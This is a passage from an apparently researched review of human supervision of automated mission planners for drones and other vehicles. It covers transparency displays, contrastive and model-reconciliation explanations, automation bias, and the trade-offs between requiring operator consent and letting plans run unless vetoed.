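### Two tests of the three levels

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with participants who directed a mixed group of simulated vehicles. In each mission, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice, and the participant chose between them. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the recommendation was wrong in three of every eight. To catch these errors, participants had to spot outside information that the software had not taken into account, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

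The simplest display showed only the basic plan. The next display added the software's reasons, both in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The most detailed display also indicated uncertainty with faded wedges, icons and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

The table uses figures from Bhaskara's (2017) review, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The first row comes from subtracting the improvements Bhaskara reports. The last column weights the two rates by the experiment's ratio of five good recommendations to three bad ones.

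| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants who saw only the plan did little better than the 62.5% accuracy they would have achieved by always accepting plan A. Adding reasons made them better at both accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Adding uncertainty information made them considerably better at rejecting bad recommendations but did not significantly change how often they accepted good ones.

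The fuller displays did not slow participants down or increase their workload. Participants trusted the software's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, although the software was wrong equally often with both. They also rejected more of its mistakes with the fullest display, which suggests the added trust was not unwarranted. Perhaps they trusted it more because the display showed what the software was uncertain about.

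A planner in real use should be wrong much less often than three times in eight, which changes the value of checking. If it were wrong five times in 100 and operators performed as they did with the fullest display, they would catch four of the five bad plans but also reject about 10 of the 95 good ones. That is worthwhile if a bad plan could lose an aircraft and the second choice is nearly as good as the first, but not if the second choice is much worse. The rates would probably change, since people may check less carefully when they rarely find anything wrong.

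Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) found similar benefits in a follow-up experiment, reported in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. With the more transparent displays, participants made better decisions and were better at judging when to trust the software. Their perceived workload did not rise significantly, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Trust in the software's ability to analyse information also rose, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*.

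The two papers describe the experiment's displays differently. The 2020 paper lists a basic plan, a plan with reasons, and a plan with reasons and uncertainty. In the earlier paper, even the simplest display included reasons, the second added predictions, and the third added uncertainty. The effects of showing predictions and showing uncertainty can be separated only if the earlier paper's description is correct, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

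People may also perform better with a display they like less. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) evaluated an interface based on the same model. Performance improved when the display showed uncertainty, but usability ratings appeared to fall. A designer who relied on those ratings might have removed the uncertainty information, which is close to what the MiDAS team had warned about.

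### When extra information stops helping

Experiments with RoboLeader, a program that recommends route changes for a convoy, give good reason to doubt that more transparency is always better. Participants guided the convoy while watching for threats and answering messages. One version of the program only recommended a change. Another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third also gave the age of the report about the hazard, such as one hour.

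In the first experiment, participants who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer bad recommendations. Those who also saw the report's age behaved much like participants who had seen no reason, and reported more trust than those who had seen only the reason. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* that the ambiguous extra information also increased effort.

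Reviewers should check the age of a report, so it makes little sense to leave it out. The problem may be that "one hour" doesn't tell a busy person what to conclude, since fog can clear or get worse in that time. A note that the fog might have cleared, with a way to request a newer report, would have given participants something to act on, though the experiment did not test this.

The second RoboLeader experiment gave participants information about both the original route and the proposed one. This time, participants who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others when the program gave reasons for its proposal, but no worse when it gave none. The same amount of detail may therefore not suit everyone.

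Other results were mixed. Selkowitz and colleagues, whose work Bhaskara reviews, asked people to monitor a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Seeing predictions helped them understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate its next state, but adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. In a 2015 route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants who saw predictions as well as reasons used more fuel than those who saw reasons alone.

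These results don't necessarily contradict Mercado's. Mercado's participants had to accept or reject a plan, and a warning about uncertainty could change that decision, but the people monitoring the robot had no such decision to make. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found a similar pattern across 17 experiments published by January 2021, with transparency looking most promising when people responded to proposals or supervised a system in which they could intervene, and less so when they only watched.

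The trend in that review favours transparency, and only two of the experiments found that it increased mental workload. But 12 of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, often students, and the samples ranged from 10 people to 176. The results are also difficult to compare because they can depend on how situation awareness is measured. One experiment measured it in two ways and found an improvement with only one of them. The other may have measured people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

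Some of the most useful evidence comes from three studies of licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator, described in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the crews responded faster to faults and found the work less complex when displays showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled. In the third study, a more independent program ran the whole plant, and separate screens showed its activities. Crews with those screens noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked its condition less often.

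A mission planner is more like that third program, since it manages a whole fleet and its reasons could easily fill a separate screen. This suggests putting each explanation on the map, beside the route or vehicle it concerns. The two experiments on unmanned vehicles provide some evidence for this. Mercado's team found no delay, but participants slowed down in the follow-up, which moved the explanations to a separate area below the map. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the layout may not have been the cause.

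## Asking the planner why it chose a plan

A display can show only the reasons its designers selected, even if it puts each one beside the route it explains. The operator may want to know something else, such as why the drone isn't following the coast. Researchers have developed two main ways for planning software to answer such questions. In contrastive explanation, the software compares its plan with an alternative that the operator names. In model reconciliation, it corrects the few beliefs that make the plan look wrong to the operator.

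### Comparing the plan with an alternative

The question "why?" can be ambiguous. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks instead of other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. An operator who asks "why route A rather than route B?" is less likely to be misunderstood in this way.

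Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of plans and collected 168 questions about them. They classed about 90% of the questions as contrastive. Those include 75 questions about why a plan contained a certain action, where the alternative was to leave the action out.

Their software answers such questions in five steps:

1. The operator names an alternative, for example by asking why the drone isn't taking route B.
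2. The software turns the question into a constraint, which here is that the drone must take route B.
3. The same planner solves the problem again with the constraint added.
4. The software checks the new plan against the original rules and shows the two plans side by side, with their differences and costs.
5. The operator accepts one of the plans or asks another question, which can add a further constraint.

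In the harbour example, the answer would be that route B is 30 km longer. The comparison can also reveal a side effect. In a warehouse example from the same paper, one robot, Tom, prepares a shelf long before another robot, Jerry, delivers a pallet to it. A user asks why Tom doesn't prepare the shelf at least eight minutes later. In the new plan, Tom is in the way when Jerry arrives, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan.

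Sometimes the question leads to a better plan, because planners often run out of time before they find the best one. The team tested the method on 840 automatically generated questions. In the most successful case, making the planner replace one action shortened the plan by about a third. The extra constraints usually added less than four seconds to planning time.

In a second study, 20 volunteers used the software to explore a warehouse plan. Ten saw two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other ten saw only the plans. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Some participants still wanted the planner's reasoning in sentences. The first group spent an average of 24 minutes on about five questions, which might be acceptable before a mission but not during one. The study did not measure whether participants understood the plan.

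### Choosing which difference to report

Plans can differ in dozens of ways, so some systems select what to tell the operator. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that steers a ship clear of other vessels. The software scores each manoeuvre by adding up penalties for collision risk, breaking the rules of navigation, and changing speed or course. To explain its choice, it finds the penalty on which the chosen manoeuvre has the biggest advantage over the alternative. It then reports that advantage in familiar terms, such as how close the ships would come to each other.

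This keeps the explanation short but leaves out whatever the alternative does better. Suppose the harbour planner gave each minute of radar exposure a weight of 1 km, too low to make it switch from route A to route B. An explanation of this kind would include the fact that A is 30 km shorter but omit its 18 extra minutes of exposure, which the commander most needs to know about.

Four experienced marine officers tried the ship system in simulated encounters. The explanations helped them understand the system's objectives and were most valuable when several vessels were nearby. They could, however, increase the officers' mental workload. The researchers had picked the alternative manoeuvres in advance, so the study did not test questions that the officers thought of themselves.

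In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) compare whole plans by cost, expected duration and number of tasks. They note that a comparison can do more than justify the robot's choice, because the person may prefer the plan the robot ranked lower.

### When the planner cannot find the alternative

The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 questions that Krarup's team generated, but plans may still have existed. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) examines this problem for systems that combine continuous changes, such as falling fuel, with sudden ones, such as switching modes. No algorithm can determine, for every problem of this kind, whether a plan exists, so a planner may return nothing even when there is one. Sarwar uses a separate analysis of which states the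 system can reach, within set bounds, to prove that there is no plan. An interface should therefore distinguish "this is impossible" from "the planner found nothing in three minutes".

If a task is impossible, the operator needs to know what prevents it. In this invented example, a drone can stay in the air for 100 minutes, and flying to a target and back takes 85. The operator believes the drone must keep 10% of its fuel in reserve, which would leave 90 minutes, enough for the trip. But the reserve is now 20%, which leaves only 80, so the planner rejects the trip.

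The drone's endurance, the length of the trip and the size of the reserve together cause the refusal. Mathematicians call such a group an irreducible infeasible set, meaning a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied at once, but can be if any one is removed. Sarwar's software uses these sets to generate explanations. For the drone, it could list all three facts, although the operator already knows two of them.

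### Correcting the operator's beliefs

Model reconciliation aims to supply only the fact that the operator is missing. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argued that planners had been explaining themselves in a "soliloquy", using only their own models. The paper's method works with two models:

- The planner's model, P, contains the starting situation, the goals, and what each action requires, achieves and costs.
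- The operator's model, O, is the operator's picture of that same planning problem, which may be incomplete or out of date.

Let C(plan, M) be the cost of a plan according to model M, and let C*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The planner picks a plan that is optimal in its own model, so C(plan, P) = C*(P). The plan needs explaining if it looks worse than some other plan to the operator:

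C(plan, O) > C*(O)

An explanation is a set of corrections, E, that changes O to agree with P on certain points. It is complete if the plan becomes optimal in the corrected model:

C(plan, O + E) = C*(O + E)

The software looks for the smallest set that achieves this. In the drone example, the plan is to stay at base and accept a penalty for missing the target. The operator thinks flying is possible and would cost less than the penalty.

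| Fact | Planner's model | Operator's model | Does the operator need a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | No, the models agree |
| Time to the target and back | 85 minutes | 85 minutes | No, the models agree |
| Fuel reserve | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| Camera storage | 500 photographs | 300 photographs | No, it doesn't affect the decision |

The explanation is that the reserve is now 20%. With this one correction, the operator can work out that the drone has 80 usable minutes for an 85-minute trip, and staying at base is then the best plan in both models.

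Finding the smallest set can take a long time, because the software may have to replan for many combinations of corrections. In tests on four block-stacking problems, the search took at most 19 seconds when the models differed in three places. With ten differences, it took nearly two hours on the slowest problem.

The smallest explanation can also stop working when the operator learns something else. Chakraborti's team gives the example of a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who expects the robot to drive off immediately needs to be told only that it must tuck its arm first. If that person later learns that the torso must be low too, the plan will again seem wrong because it appears to lack a step. A slightly longer explanation, which adds that tucking the arm lowers the torso, would prevent this.

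A planner can also choose a plan that needs less explaining. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) describes software that weighs the burden of explaining its best plan against the drawbacks of following one the person already expects. Plans that need less explaining can be much worse. In an experiment with a simulated rescue robot, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while plans that needed no correction had an average cost of 16. The drone can't use the expected plan at all, because that plan would break the rule on reserves.

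### Do people understand the corrections?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the method with a robot searching a damaged building. Rubble had blocked some paths and opened others, so the robot's map differed from its human commander's.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot's role and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. People with no limit on what they could say mostly marked every difference between the maps. When asked to give as little information as possible, most people marked the smallest set of changes that made the plan optimal. People can therefore produce the kind of explanation the software looks for, but may not do so unless they have a reason to be brief.

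In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether plans were optimal or merely workable. They won 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who asked for explanations judged the plans correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. When a plan was optimal on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

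These results show that people can follow corrections to a map. They are weaker evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes, because none of the plans was unworkable. Participants were nevertheless told to expect heavy penalties for accepting an unworkable plan. Two of the three types of explanation always proved that the plan was optimal, so anyone who simply trusted those explanations would have answered correctly.

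### MIRIAM, an assistant for underwater vehicles

Operators can use a chat window called MIRIAM, which researchers at Heriot-Watt University developed with the company SeeByte, to ask about underwater vehicles, such as why one is spiralling towards the surface. MIRIAM compares the mission data with a tree of possible reasons, such as getting a GPS fix or moving to a safer depth, and gives each a confidence level of high, medium or low.

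The researchers built the tree by recording an expert's commentary on videos of missions. This method works with any planner, including one whose calculations nobody can interpret. But the answers reflect the expert's understanding of the vehicle, so they may be wrong if the plan was chosen for a reason the expert never thought of.

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested three styles of explanation on 21 people who worked with software for underwater vehicles. Each person watched three videos that used one of the styles, then rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had improved their understanding.

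| Style of explanation | Average rating for how the vehicles work | Average rating for what they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.57 | 6.14 |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.05 | 5.57 |
| One detailed reason | 4.81 | 5.19 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored significantly higher than either of the other styles. The participants already knew a lot about these vehicles, so the extra detail may have been redundant. Giving only the likeliest reason also made the assistant appear to change its mind in one video, when new data changed which reason was likeliest. Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups.

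The team later wrote in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) that the explanations had "marginally improved" operators' mental models. Even this modest claim is hard to support, because there was no comparison group without explanations and the participants rated their own understanding. Self-ratings are weak evidence because an operator can feel well informed and still wrongly predict the vehicle's next move.

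### Contrastive explanations against none at all

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) did include a group that received no explanations. The software in this study chooses actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches coffee from a staff kitchen. A full explanation of why it picked up its own staff card has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

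The analysis covered 104 people, who read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both machines, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. For the drone, median trust was 3.67 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.5 with none. In two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

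Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two situations and full ones in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. Winikoff suggests that some contrastive explanations used an alternative that participants didn't have in mind. One explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Letting the user name the alternative would avoid this problem.

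Winikoff regards both machines as trustworthy, so higher trust counts as a good result here. The study does not show whether either kind of explanation would have helped people reject a bad decision.

### When the software misjudges what the operator believes

The 2017 paper on model reconciliation assumed that the software already had an accurate copy of the operator's model. In practice, the software would have to estimate that model, and if the estimate is wrong, a true explanation can be useless to the operator.

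Suppose the software wrongly estimates that the drone operator knows about the 20% reserve but thinks the trip takes 75 minutes. The smallest correction would then be that the trip takes 85 minutes. The operator already knows this, but believes the drone has 90 minutes to make it. The refusal still looks unreasonable, and the operator may now suspect that the planner's arithmetic is wrong.

A decision may also have several equally small explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users do not value them equally. If the airspace over the target had closed without the operator's knowledge, either the closure or the new fuel reserve would be enough to justify the refusal. An operator who heard only about the airspace might wait two hours for it to reopen, then get a second refusal because of the fuel.

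Contrastive questions depend less on estimates of what the operator knows, because the operator supplies the alternative. They may also reveal the operator's mistaken belief. For example, an operator who asks why the drone can't make an 85-minute trip with 90 minutes of fuel has shown which number they have wrong. In 2020, MIRIAM's developers still listed estimating a user's general knowledge as a problem for future research.

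### True reasons for a bad plan

An explanation can be accurate even if the planner has the wrong goals. If the harbour commander asks why the drone is taking route A, the planner can correctly answer that A is 30 km shorter. Model reconciliation might add that radar exposure does not count towards the score. The commander would then understand why the planner chose A, but would still want B. In the formal definition, an explanation succeeds if it makes the plan optimal in the operator's picture of the planner's problem, whether or not the plan is good for the mission.

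Explanations can also persuade people to abandon sound judgements. In Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, 57 people with some experience of AI checked 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. They judged each alert before and after seeing advice from an AI system, which was wrong about six of the alerts.

| Support | Correct decisions | Correct first judgements kept when the AI was wrong |
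|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 57% |
| Explanations on a dashboard | 74% | 29% |
| Explanations in a chat | 71% | 11% |

The explanations made people more accurate overall because the AI was usually right, but much worse at resisting it when it was wrong. This problem was worse with the chat than with the dashboard, even though both drew on the same evidence. The system detected attacks and did not plan missions, so the percentages may not apply to planners, but an operator reviewing a plausible plan faces a similar temptation to accept it.

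*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations helped people judge a language model's plans more accurately and had little effect on trust. The results also suggested that a model could gain trust by refining its plan, even when its planning had not really improved.

### When the planner's model is wrong

Now suppose that headquarters had raised the drone's fuel reserve to 20% because of a storm and lowered it to 10% again afterwards, but nobody changed the planner's figure back. The operator's figure of 10% is right, but model reconciliation would still present 20% as the correction, because it takes every correction from the planner's model. An operator who accepted it would cancel a mission that the drone could fly.

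The explanation is still useful if the operator treats it as a claim to check, because it identifies the number that has to change. With the reserve set to 10%, the planner has 90 minutes of flight time available, and the drone can make the trip and land with five minutes of fuel above the reserve. Chakraborti's 2017 paper allows for this kind of change in principle, since the person may respond to an explanation by negotiating a change to the robot's model. But the paper's algorithms only bring the person's model closer to the robot's.

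The contrastive method cannot repair this error either. Krarup's software only adds constraints, so any plan it finds was already allowed under the original model. Asking about an alternative therefore cannot produce a flight that the 20% rule forbids. The operator, or someone with the authority, has to edit the rule.

When a plan is wrong because the planner lacks a goal, operators need to add the goal as well as change the plan. The harbour commander could get route B by asking for it, but the same problem would recur at the next harbour unless somebody also gave radar exposure a weight or a limit.

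Correcting a planner can also make its plan worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied users who could edit the plans of AI agents that carried out everyday tasks. The users' edits improved a plan that contained an error, but worsened plans that were already perfect. If the planner replanned after each correction and showed what had changed, the operator would have a chance to notice such damage. For example, if lowering the fuel reserve made the planner send the drone out in a strong headwind, the operator could see, before approving the flight, how little fuel would be left.

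## Approving a plan or letting it run unless vetoed

Under management by consent, a plan runs only after the operator approves it, while under management by exception, it runs unless the operator vetoes it in time. Both give the operator a chance to stop a plan that would, for example, land a drone almost out of fuel. Management by exception lets one person supervise more vehicles, but it also lets plans run that nobody has looked at.

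### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale describing how a person and a computer can share a decision. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) used the scale to compare ways of supervising drones.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
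| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves (consent) |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time (exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

At levels 5 and 6, the computer proposes one plan and the operator can refuse it. The only difference is that a level 5 plan needs the operator's approval to run, while a level 6 plan runs unless the operator vetoes it in time.

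A system can use different levels for different decisions. OPS-USERS needs the operator's approval (level 5) for schedules and weapon launches, but its vehicles can swap tasks without permission.

### When the operator doesn't answer

The choice between consent and exception depends largely on whether it is worse to run a bad plan or to miss a good one. Let p be the probability that a plan is bad, H the harm from running a bad plan, and D the harm from failing to run a good one in time. If the operator doesn't respond, the average cost is:

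- under exception, p × H
- under consent, (1 − p) × D

If one plan in 20 is bad, letting plans run unless vetoed is the better default as long as 0.05H < 0.95D, or H < 19D.

Time pressure raises D. If two drones are about to collide, waiting for approval could destroy both, while an unnecessary turn wastes only a little fuel. H is lower when an operator can reverse the mistake, for example by recalling a drone that has gone to the wrong bay. A missile strike on the wrong target is irreversible, so H is enormous even if the planner is rarely wrong.

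Nobody can measure these losses exactly, but a rough comparison is often enough. The formula assumes that unanswered plans are no worse than others, but an operator may fail to respond because something unexpected has happened, which is also when the planner is most likely to be using outdated information.

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of the US Army's Patriot missile system, which often ran at about level 6. During the Iraq war, it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators didn't realise that the guidance system had locked on to the aircraft by mistake, so they had no reason to use a veto.

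Mitchell and colleagues summarise simulations in which Ruff and colleagues compared consent with exception. In a 2002 study with one, two or four drones, consent produced better performance and situation awareness than either manual control or exception. A 2004 study found no significant difference between the two. Participants tended to carry out the computer's recommendation themselves before the veto period ended, so they treated exception much like consent. In a follow-up with four drones, shorter veto periods increased workload and worsened performance.

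### Four drones and one operator

Mitchell and colleagues ran their own experiment with 12 people, nine of them US Air Force officers or members of an officer training programme. Each participant supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute missions, with 19 targets to destroy on a fixed timetable. Unexpected events, such as a new threat or a change of target, required a change of plan seven times in the quieter mission and 13 times in the busier one.

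Three participants used each of four kinds of support:

- **Level 1** showed the timetable as a table of text.
- **Level 2** showed it as a coloured timeline.
- **Level 4** also marked periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested which deadlines to delay.
- **Level 6** armed and fired the weapons automatically, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to cancel.

Nobody used level 5, so the experiment did not compare waiting for approval with proceeding unless vetoed. Even at level 6, only arming and firing went ahead unless vetoed. Participants still had to change the routes and target lists themselves.

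In the busier mission, the level 6 group scored significantly higher than the level 4 group (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than the other two groups. The scores did not differ significantly in the quieter mission. Drones at level 6 also spent the least time waiting for attention, partly because, by design, the software didn't have to wait for anyone to press the fire button.

The level 6 group also received the highest ratings for understanding the current situation. However, those ratings depended partly on how long drones loitered at targets because the operator hadn't noticed them. Automatic firing would reduce that time even if the operator understood the situation no better.

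The report's summary says that participants made more catastrophic errors under management by exception, meaning attacks on targets they had since been ordered to leave alone. There were only eight such errors, one in the quieter mission and seven in the busier one. The level 1 group made the most, followed by the level 6 group. The differences between the four groups were far from significant (p = 0.878), and with three people in each group, one careless participant could have changed the ranking.

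Participants at level 1 made errors by firing on the wrong target themselves, perhaps because they were overloaded, whereas those at level 6 failed to stop the software from firing, which Mitchell and colleagues attribute to complacency. Level 6 participants correctly stopped 13 attacks. They used the veto box for only five of these and stopped the other eight by removing the target from the drone's plan. A system that updated the plan directly from new orders would not have relied on the operator to veto the attack or remove the target.

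The level 4 group did worst overall, even though its software never acted without permission. When the display highlighted busy periods far ahead, participants tried to fix the whole schedule and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. Asking operators to decide more can therefore worsen supervision.

### Two time budgets

Requiring consent for every plan can take up too much of the operator's time. Suppose a planner proposes a plan every 30 seconds and the operator needs 15 seconds to review each one. Reviews then take 50% of the operator's time. If messages and other tasks take another 25%, the operator's utilisation, the share of mission time spent on tasks other than monitoring, is 75%. Mitchell and colleagues, citing earlier research, say utilisation should not exceed 70%.

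Cutting each review to 13.5 seconds would bring utilisation down to exactly 70%, but the operator would hardly notice the difference. The threshold is better understood as a warning that delays are starting to grow quickly. In a simple queueing model, where tasks arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait before the operator starts a new task is:

wait = average task length × u / (1 − u)

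Here u is utilisation. If the average task takes 15 seconds, the wait is 15 seconds at 50% utilisation, 35 seconds at 70%, 45 seconds at 75% and 135 seconds at 90%. A fast planner can easily push an operator past these levels. OPS-USERS could produce an improved plan every ten seconds, and reviewing each one for 15 seconds would take 150% of the operator's time.

Management by exception avoids the queue because plans don't wait for the operator. Suppose the operator glances at the planning screen every 30 seconds and has 20 seconds to veto each plan. If plans appear at random moments, a third of them start before the operator's next glance:

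share unseen = 1 − 20/30 = 1/3

At 120 plans an hour, 40 would run unseen. If one plan in 20 were bad, about two of those 40 would be bad.

The operator also needs time to review a plan after noticing it. If the window is 20 seconds and the review takes 15, the operator has to notice the plan within five seconds of it appearing, which happens only one time in six.

| Veto window | Plans that run unseen | Plans the operator has time to review fully |
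|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67% | 0% |
| 20 seconds | 33% | 17% |
| 30 seconds | 0% | 50% |
| 45 seconds | 0% | 100% |

For every plan to get a full review, the veto window has to be at least as long as the gap between glances plus the review time, which here is 45 seconds. An alarm could shorten the gap, but not if the operator is busy with another task.

Even with a 45-second veto window, reviewing every plan would take 50% of the operator's time, the same as under management by consent. Management by exception saves work only if the operator skips or shortens some reviews, so designers need to decide which plans can safely run without review.

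### How a proposed plan affects the reviewer

A reviewer with enough time can still approve a bad plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe automation bias as a failure to look for evidence against a computer's answer, or a tendency to disregard such evidence.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how 30 airline pilots changed a flight's route to avoid bad weather. All of the pilots could sketch routes on a map and see the time and fuel each route would need. Ten had only this tool, ten could also ask the computer for a route, and ten saw the computer's suggestion automatically.

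In the first case, the computer's route was reasonable. In the third, the software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that might have merged.

| Design | Chose the computer's reasonable route | Chose the computer's poor route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

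Pilots in the sketching group never saw the computer's suggestion, so those who appear in the table arrived at the same route themselves.

The first case provides strong evidence that suggestions affect choices, but they did no harm there. The third case is more worrying but less conclusive. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, another account of the study by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but this compares four pilots with one. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about a 30% chance of a gap at least that large if the designs made no difference.

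The pilots' comments as they worked are more informative than the totals. Those who had to sketch a route chose it one leg at a time. In the first case, this made them zoom in on the map, where they could see how close the storm was, and six of the ten picked a route farther from it. Most of the others looked at the computer's route on a national map and decided it was fine.

In the third case, the pilots looked for alternatives but judged them more strictly than the computer's plan, so blind trust does not explain what they did. Nine of the ten pilots who saw an automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch. Several found a better route to the west but rejected it because the last third had moderate turbulence, then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was.

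An approval screen could counter this by applying the same checks to every option. If it shows turbulence on the western route, it should also show how far the storms near the eastern route might move. The operator could also sketch a rough route before seeing the planner's proposal, but this takes time and has risks. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. All ten who saw an automatic suggestion chose the better northern route.

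The bias may be stronger when time is short. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, review research showing that stress can narrow people's attention and make them consider fewer alternatives and commit more strongly to a first choice. If the screen shows the planner's option first, a hurried operator may have more trouble rejecting it than the pilots did.

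### An error buried in an approved plan

Sometimes the error is in a part of the plan that the reviewer has little reason to examine. In 1999, a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, had an accident while taxiing, reportedly because its mission plan set the taxi speed far too high. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, treats problems with automated flight control as one of three main types of control problem, along with confusing controls and handovers between control stations.

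A mission plan can contain thousands of values, and a person who approves the route has not necessarily checked the speed at every point on the ground. Requiring consent for the whole plan would not solve this, because the person would approve a wrong speed along with everything else.

Software can easily catch this kind of error by comparing each value with a permitted range. A taxi speed close to take-off speed should stop the plan from reaching the operator, or at least appear at the top of the approval screen. A range check cannot catch a wrong value that looks normal, such as the fuel reserve still set at 20% after headquarters had lowered it to 10%. For errors like that, the screen could list the values that have changed since the last approved plan and those that most affect the result.

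The operator also needs a way to stop the vehicle after approving the plan. A drone that accelerates too much while taxiing gives the operator only seconds to react, so the vehicle should automatically limit its speed to a safe level.

### Deciding which actions need consent

Recent designs vary the level of automation within a mission. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. The software gathers and interprets information largely by itself. It also carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping boats out of each other's way, and then informs the operator, who can override them where that is still physically possible. Actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict need human approval. Before the mission, the team can lock critical actions so that nobody can switch them to automatic during it.

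In the detailed version of the design, an action in the "human-approved" mode runs when the operator approves it or when a visible countdown ends. On Sheridan's scale, this is exception rather than consent. A locked action could therefore run without anyone's approval, and an operator who trusted the label might not hurry to object.

The evidence for the design is thin. Two naval experts tried interfaces for two fixed levels of automation in a scenario that became more urgent, and neither level was clearly better throughout. Two other experts then evaluated the mixed version, which is still a concept. Neerincx and colleagues similarly recommend deciding in advance when people will be able to intervene, especially in ethically sensitive or high-impact decisions. They based their advice on earlier research and two expert workshops, not on a test of the resulting plans.

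Combined with the time budgets, these designs suggest the following procedure:

1. **List the actions separately.** A single plan may include changing a search route, entering radar cover and firing a weapon, which do not all need the same level of control.
2. **Require consent for serious harm that nobody can undo.** Lock these actions before the mission and don't let a countdown approve them. Legal duties may require human judgement over the use of force in any case.
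3. **Let the vehicle act at once when waiting is more dangerous.** Avoiding a collision is the obvious example. Set limits on what the vehicle may do, and have it report afterwards.
4. **Consider exception for the remaining actions.** Measure how often operators look at the screen and how long they take to review a plan. If the veto window is shorter than the two combined, some plans will run without a full review, which is acceptable only if the operator can reverse them cheaply.
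5. **Add up the operator's workload.** If utilisation is above 70%, reduce the number of vehicles, add an operator or combine minor approvals. Don't save time by removing consent from dangerous actions.
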